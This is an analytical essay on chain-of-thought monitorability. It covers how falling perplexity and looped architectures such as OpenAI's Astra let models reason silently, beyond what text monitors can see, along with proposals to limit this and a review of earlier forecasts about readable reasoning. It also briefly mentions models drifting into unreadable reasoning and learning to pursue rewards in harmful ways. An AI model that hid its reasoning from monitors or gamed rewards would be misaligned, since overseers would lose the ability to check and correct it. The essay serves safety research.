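draganover's main claim is that silent ability rises as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −log P(token that actually came next)

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the next three tokens in a text. The average of their negative natural logarithms is about 0.77. Perplexity, for which lower is better, is e raised to that average, or about 2.15. The model's predictions were therefore about as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

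In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the log-perplexity of the company's models on its internal code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the latest of the three.

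Training that lowers perplexity directly rewards silent reasoning, because people often think before they write and the text shows only the result. A line of code may depend on a function defined 200 lines earlier, and the total on an invoice depends on all the other figures. To predict such a token, a model has to do the work in a single pass.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by OpenAI on 10 November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues found that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some architectural changes. They describe this ability as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. draganover wants every leading developer to publish the relation between perplexity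 and this ability for its own models, and also checks it on models with downloadable weights, 25 of them by Barlark's count.

The cause of this correlation is uncertain because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and bigger, and they may have seen more of the test questions. OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI used little held-out data, as the company admits, and that it changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort the comparison.

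Zvi also points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. This is hard to reconcile with a silent horizon that doubles every year, if perplexity drives it. Other developers' models may account for the trend in those years, or small improvements in perplexity may have a larger effect than they seem to. Something else in training may also matter.

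Those three years do help to separate the value of better prediction from the value of written reasoning. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI with a comparison that IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, sets out in detail. Kaplan put OpenAI's perplexity figures next to scores on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many capability benchmarks:

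| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and gained 10 points. o1 predicted no better than GPT-4o but had learned to reason at length in text, and it gained 15.5 points. o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in perplexity. Other effects of reinforcement learning may account for some of the reasoning models' gains, but most of OpenAI's progress in this period did not depend on thinking more in each forward pass. Pachocki agrees that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

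### The case of GPT-6 Astra

Two days before Astra's release in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. According to Fortune, Pachocki and several colleagues responded that the report had unduly alarmed safety researchers and that OpenAI had limited the looping. Pachocki said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

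He used "depth" to mean the number of layers that data passes through before the model writes a token. OpenAI has never published this number for GPT-4. If GPT-4's depth were 120, Astra's would be at most 240, whether it used separate layers or repeated the same ones. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this statement that Astra has three or four loops. A network that ran all of its 60 layers four times would have a depth of exactly 240.

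On this view, looping through a model's layers again is no worse for oversight than adding ordinary layers, which developers had done for years without complaint. A plan that needs 1,000 layers of computation still has to pass through the text several times, whether the model has 120 layers or 240. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, similarly argues that reusing layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought. It may reduce the number of tokens the model needs to write, but so would making the model bigger. He attributes shorter reasoning mainly to stronger models making fewer mistakes and so having less to correct. GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80 per cent more tokens than the larger Sol for similar performance, and nobody had called Sol less interpretable because it used fewer.

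*Astra is hard to monitor* argues for the contrary reading. It quotes the system card, the safety report released with the model, in which OpenAI itself reports that Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The post says written reasoning will probably become even harder to monitor and that no backup looks promising. Raschka accepts that monitorability fell but sees no evidence that looping was the cause.

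draganover's analysis gives some. According to Barlark, OpenAI's own fit of silent ability against perplexity included Astra, which made Astra look as if it were on the trend. When draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra came out about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. So the Astra models did much more silent reasoning than their perplexity would predict. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that some architectural changes help. It isn't proof, because Astra differs from its predecessors in more than its loops, and one family of models can't separate those differences.

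OpenAI's assurance about depth is also incomplete, because a limit of twice GPT-4's depth restricts how many layers a model can use in a row but not how much it does in them. The merging method for the swapped cups could follow twice as many swaps with one extra layer. A modest increase in depth could therefore greatly improve what a model can do without text on some tasks, and the horizon is a better guide to that than the number of layers.

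### What relying on text costs now

The same models can do far longer tasks when they can write out their reasoning. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon on software tasks at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5.5, a later model, presumably does at least as well with text, but its horizon without text is about 3 minutes, so the ratio is at least 45 or so. Part of that gap comes from the tasks, because METR tested software work rather than short questions and let the models run code and correct their mistakes. But a correction for these differences would have to be enormous to close the gap.

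Ward and colleagues contrast the yearly doubling of the silent horizon with METR's finding that the ordinary horizon doubles every few months. If the ordinary horizon doubled every six months, its ratio to the silent horizon would double each year. The 25-minute estimate for OpenAI's internal model suggests that the silent horizon may have begun to catch up, but measuring by how much would require a matching figure for the same model with written reasoning.

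A developer who banned written reasoning today would lose most of what the models can do on long tasks. The difference is smaller between a model that reasons only in text and one that also loops a little. How much performance OpenAI lost by keeping the long reasoning in text depends on why it stopped at a few loops. If more loops would have made Astra worse for the same compute, as Astral Codex Ten supposes, it lost none. If OpenAI stopped early to keep the reasoning readable, as its researchers' statements suggest, it gave up some performance, but it hasn't published how much.

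Several groups have asked developers to accept such a loss. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers' ability to rely on the chain of thought may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Korbak and Balesni later worked at OpenAI, which dismissed them and a third safety researcher around the start of October 2026. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that keeping AI systems legible was one of the three researchers' main concerns before they left. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

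*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to prefer designs that need written text for long reasoning until other methods of looking inside a model give similar insight. For example, developers might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read, and so choose to accept a small monitorability tax. The forum qualifies the advice with "all else equal" and says that other considerations may override it.

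A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose ground to one that doesn't. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes a fear among several safety researchers that OpenAI had started a race towards more recurrence. In response, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, that none will pass until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. He expects new and unpredictable abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

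Kaplan accepts that stronger base models can do more reasoning without showing it in the text, but doubts that a limit on perplexity would work. Developers could game the measure, and they might turn to more reinforcement learning, which raises capability without affecting perplexity and can teach a model to pursue rewards in harmful ways. He would rather limit models by how they perform after all their training, and bring in resident outside auditors. According to Barlark's summary, draganover argues that stopping the growth of silent reasoning probably requires stopping improvements in perplexity, but that this wouldn't be enough to keep reasoning readable, since developers could still add loops.

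## Who foresaw the outcome, and how have the forecasters explained it?

Several people expected written reasoning to help AI systems before there was strong evidence that it would, but none estimated how much. Some of those who argued over the cost of readable reasoning have since commented on the outcome. The three main interpretations are that the critics were wrong, that nobody has tested what they predicted, or that they were right about the long run but too early.

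### Forecasts made before the gains were clear

Christiano has the earliest claim to having foreseen the outcome. A footnote in his July 2023 post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* points to two of his proposals, from 2015 and 2016, in which models solve harder problems by writing out their reasoning and dividing up tasks. He admitted that he included the footnote mostly out of pride at how well that picture was holding up. But those proposals described a way to build a trustworthy system, which is different from predicting that developers would choose it because it performs better.

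Users also discovered the technique before researchers named it. According to Christiano, users came up with an "inner monologue" for GPT-3 several times independently within two months of its release in 2020, and OpenAI staff had discussed the idea before they trained the model. The technique didn't spread further because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* credits users of the forum 4chan with discovering that a model's own output could serve as its scratch paper. Forecasters in 2021 could therefore have known about the technique, though not about the large gains it would bring. Zhu and Dai could not have known about either because they wrote in 2019.

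Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) is a fictional history of the next five years. In its 2024, models write "notes-to-self" that carry their reasoning from one forward pass to the next. The results are disappointing even after extra training, because the models get distracted and drift into gibberish. By 2025, developers have lost interest in making models bigger. Instead, they have them run for longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" that combine many calls to a model, and they train whole bureaucracies by reinforcement learning.

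The part about 2025 is the most specific of the early forecasts, and it was nearly right. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and other developers were soon training models to reason at length too. The part about 2024 was too pessimistic, since written steps had already tripled the largest PaLM model's score on grade-school mathematics in 2022. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the essay's notes were basically chain of thought and that he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. He said he had been totally wrong to expect developers to train their agents on games such as Diplomacy, because they used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

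Readability hardly matters in Kokotajlo's story. His safety researchers of 2025 ask the models whether they are aligned and set traps for them, but he does not describe the researchers reading the models' notes. He foresaw that longer thinking would improve results, but did not suggest that it might also make oversight easier.

### A hope that doubled as a worry

Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, was the organisation that came closest to connecting the two. In November 2021 it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, based on the hypothesis that training language models to produce visible thoughts could make them more understandable, "and perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal" (MIRI, 2021).

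MIRI wanted writers to produce text adventures in which the game master's thoughts accompany every turn. In its sample, the player hears a shout at a magical academy and asks a roommate what it was. The game master first notes that the roommate recognises the voice of an aggressive student who fights with fire, and will worry about what that student might burn down. The roommate's reply follows from those notes. If a model worked this way, a reader could predict the next turn from its thoughts, or change the thoughts and get a different story.

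The plan needed about 100 such stories of 1,000 steps each, or some 30 million words. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten and $1 million for the next hundred, or $10 a step for the larger batch. A few months later, Wei and colleagues got useful reasoning out of large models with eight worked examples, and Kojima and colleagues then did the same with one sentence. Models seem to have needed much less special data than the project's designers had supposed, though a long story may well need more help than a short arithmetic problem.

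Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that rely on readable thoughts, but he found it plausible that the data would make models more capable, for example by keeping a story's plot and world consistent. MIRI had a policy of trying such projects privately first, so it worked on this one in secret for part of 2021. It went public because progress was slow, others were publishing similar results, and the likely gains in capability looked fairly modest. Soares therefore got the direction of the effect right while most critics expected a loss, though he underestimated the gain and treated it as a possible hazard.

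In August 2022, Lanham cited a model that had already scored 50.3 per cent on the MATH benchmark by writing out its reasoning. In a later interview she sounded less sure that this approach would last. She thought another technique might let a model vary how much it computes without leaving a transparent record, and she worried more than before that ordinary progress in AI would make her research useless. She still thought a few people should bet on the existing approach continuing.

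### An argument that text would hold its own

The fullest case that text would beat its rivals came in March 2023 from Fabien Roger, in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*. He proposed three hypotheses about the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks:

1. They will have language models at their core.
2. Those models won't be able to find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass.
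3. They will solve complex tasks by writing English text.

Roger called these hypotheses likely, but gave them only about a 20 per cent chance if such systems arrive before 2030. That figure is the chance that all three hypotheses hold, so it is not necessarily a forecast against text. Three independent claims, each with a probability of 58 per cent, would also have a joint probability of about 20 per cent (0.58³ ≈ 0.2).

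Part of his argument was that writing lets a model do more computation in sequence. He calculated that writing 4,000 tokens gives a model 400 times as many sequential steps as reading them, even if only one token in ten holds a useful intermediate result. He then gave two reasons why a design that passes its full internal state from step to step wouldn't do better still. First, having to choose a word makes the model keep what is important, discard noise and commit to one line of reasoning. Second, models can already reason in text, but they would have to learn an internal language from scratch, with very little reward along the way.

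The Coconut experiments support the second reason better than the first. The model had to learn written steps before internal ones, but it apparently did better on logic puzzles because it didn't have to commit to one branch.

Roger also listed what would prove him wrong. Reinforcement learning with enough compute might produce a private language more powerful than English, or a new design with more internal steps might outcompete the standard transformer. Both have begun to happen on a small scale. Some models' reasoning contains unreadable passages, and Astra uses loops.

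His forecast was also weaker than it first appears, because by "English" he meant text that could contain information hidden from human readers. He thought that Lanham's stricter condition, under which a model has to write out every important step, would severely limit what it could do, because many tasks are much easier to learn to do in one pass than to make explicit. He therefore agreed with the critics about complete legibility, even though he had argued most explicitly that text would stay competitive. A commenter under his post doubted the looser version too, and expected that training for performance would make the text hard to interpret unless developers accepted large trade-offs.

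### What the participants said later

MIRI closed the Visible Thoughts Project in May 2024, four months before OpenAI announced o1. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organization's leaders had hoped to build a new kind of data set and to find somebody who could run such projects without much supervision. Neither happened, and a data set that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful more than two years later. These are reasons to end a slow project in a fast-moving field, but they don't show whether the data would have made a model more understandable or more capable.

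Wentworth has held to his view that people can't divide up hard problems well. In a later exchange on LessWrong, another writer suggested that an AI simulating three months of Yudkowsky's thinking could run copies of itself to produce what he would think of in six months. Wentworth replied that many computations can't be sped up much by parallel work without exponential resources. If the copies work one after another instead, each can pass on only a little of what it knows. Making each copy do something as trivial as a single logic gate would avoid this problem, but then the safety of each copy would no longer guarantee that the whole system is safe.

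Wentworth added that Ought had tried roughly this experiment and that it "did not work at all." That overstates the failure, since Ought's judges did somewhat better with split-up arguments than with bare claims. But his theoretical point fits the success of chain of thought well. A model that reasons in one long text works in sequence and can reread everything it has written, so it avoids most of the bottleneck he described.

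By March 2023, according to Roger, Ought had shifted its focus to another project, and he knew of nobody else working on factored cognition.

Christiano made the most checkable statements, in the discussion under his 2023 post. A critic there argued that dividing tasks into understandable parts hardly helped the models of the time, and that developers would train whole systems on results instead. Christiano offered to bet, and set out what he expected:

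| Christiano's expectation in 2023 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| The gap between immediate answers and answers that use written reasoning or tools will keep growing | It has grown a great deal, though silent reasoning may recently have sped up |
| There is a 50 per cent chance that splitting work among separate contexts will clearly help about as much as chain of thought | At equal compute it has usually done worse, with exceptions such as very long inputs |
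| Models that learn from results will still use reasoning steps that look understandable | Mostly true, apart from mixed languages and some gibberish |
| Training whole systems on results will make at most a marginal difference | False: o1 scored 74.4 per cent on the AIME, and GPT-4o scored 9.3 |

The critic correctly predicted that training on results would make a big difference. But the critic also expected models to move their chain of thought inside the network, and the leading models haven't done that for hard problems. So Christiano was more accurate than the critic about where the reasoning would happen, but less accurate about how developers would improve it.

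Christiano, the best-known supporter of readable reasoning, still doubted its competitiveness after chain of thought had succeeded. In the same discussion, he guessed that human-level AI relying on chain of thought alone would not be competitive enough. He proposed using written reasoning and decomposition to raise performance, then training the results back into the model, much as in iterated amplification. He thought that rewarding steps an overseer approved of, instead of training the model to imitate them, might cut the risk of a fatal lack of competitiveness by 30 per cent.

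Others came to value readable reasoning without settling how much it reduces competitiveness. Shah had once used the example of Ramanujan to question whether people can always split up hard problems. In July 2025 he co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with Korbak, Balesni, Kokotajlo, Roger and others, including Shlegeris, who had worked on the first amplification experiment. They described AI systems that think in human language as a "unique opportunity" for safety. That view is compatible with believing that a tree of people, each working on part of a problem, would never have matched Ramanujan.

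### Text was an asset, so the critics were wrong

The best evidence for this reading is that OpenAI and DeepSeek trained models to write out their reasoning because the models then solved more problems. This was a commercial choice that involved no alignment tax, since nobody had to persuade the companies to give up performance for the sake of oversight.

The rival system that the critics imagined, one that reasons well without words, also didn't exist yet. GPT-3's users discovered the technique several times, so its success can't have depended on one laboratory's luck.

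A challenge for this view is that most of the critics were talking about stricter constraints than written text, and researchers who measured the disadvantages of such constraints usually found some.

Lin's 2022 prediction is a better one to criticize, because it was about language models that write out their reasoning. But written steps have helped most in mathematics and programming, the fields he excepted, and several models have drifted away from ordinary language, as he predicted. Anyone who says Lin was wrong has to argue that this drift is mostly a harmless by-product, as Jozdien's results suggest.

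### Nobody tested what the critics predicted

Today's reasoning models work in one long context, learn from whether their answers are right, and usually act without anyone checking the steps. Factored cognition with process supervision differs on all three points. On this reading, the success of o1 does not refute the critics, because they doubted a different method.

Supporters of factored cognition drew this distinction before the outcome was known. In 2022, a researcher at Ought welcomed Lanham's proposal but pointed out that Ought was avoiding training the reasoning process end to end and was breaking it into steps that didn't share the larger context.

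Christiano thought language-model agents were safe because they could take individual steps that a person would rate highly, so nobody would need to specify a measurable goal that the system could game. Developers of reasoning models do specify such goals whenever they reward a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Most of that safeguard is therefore gone, even though the models still reason in readable text.

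Radhakrishnan and colleagues, and Tran and Kiela, did split up the reasoning, so it is too strong to say that nobody has. They found a real loss of performance, but not the collapse that Yudkowsky expected. A defender could reply that the experiments were small, and that no developer has put as much effort into training a model to split up its reasoning as DeepSeek put into R1. That's fair, but it also means the experiments aren't firm proof that the critics were right.

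It's also possible that both sides asked for more legibility than an overseer needs. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR accepted that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but its experiments suggested that the text might still contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. If so, looser text provides a good part of the benefit expected from factored cognition, and the untested version matters less. The drop in monitorability that OpenAI reported for Astra is a reason to doubt that this will last.

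### The critics were right, but early

Some critics explicitly meant the long run, including the commenter under Lanham's post who expected bigger end-to-end models to win eventually. On this view, text gave transformers a temporary way around their fixed number of layers, and models will need it less as they get better at reasoning in a single pass or start to loop. Christiano's guess that chain of thought alone wouldn't be competitive enough is consistent with this view. The developments to watch are the ones Roger said would prove him wrong.

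People were still arguing about this under Christiano's post after DeepSeek released its reasoning models. One commenter thought the prediction that reasoning would move inside the network was largely false as long as transformers remained dominant, because they couldn't reliably combine even two facts internally. The reply was that a model forced to answer immediately still gets most questions right, and needs visible reasoning only for the hardest ones. Both could be broadly true of the models of the time. But developers compete largely on the hardest problems, so visible reasoning matters more to competition than the reply suggests.

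The main difficulty for this reading is the gap between GPT-5's time horizon with written reasoning, about 137 minutes, and GPT-5.5's 3 minutes without it. Even if the longer horizon had stopped growing altogether, a silent horizon that doubled every year would have needed about five and a half years to catch up:

log₂(137 ÷ 3) ≈ 5.5

The recent estimate for OpenAI's internal model suggests that the silent horizon, the length of task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning, may have begun to catch up. But better silent reasoning could also improve written reasoning, since a model that does more in each pass can write more useful steps.

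The critics also gave no dates, so their forecast that silent systems would eventually win can't be proved wrong. The timing matters a great deal for safety. Christiano argued that if agents built from readable steps work well, AI will reach any given level of ability with weaker individual models, including the level at which it can help with alignment research. If readable reasoning stays competitive until AI reaches that level, it could achieve much of what its supporters wanted, even if a silent system later overtakes it.
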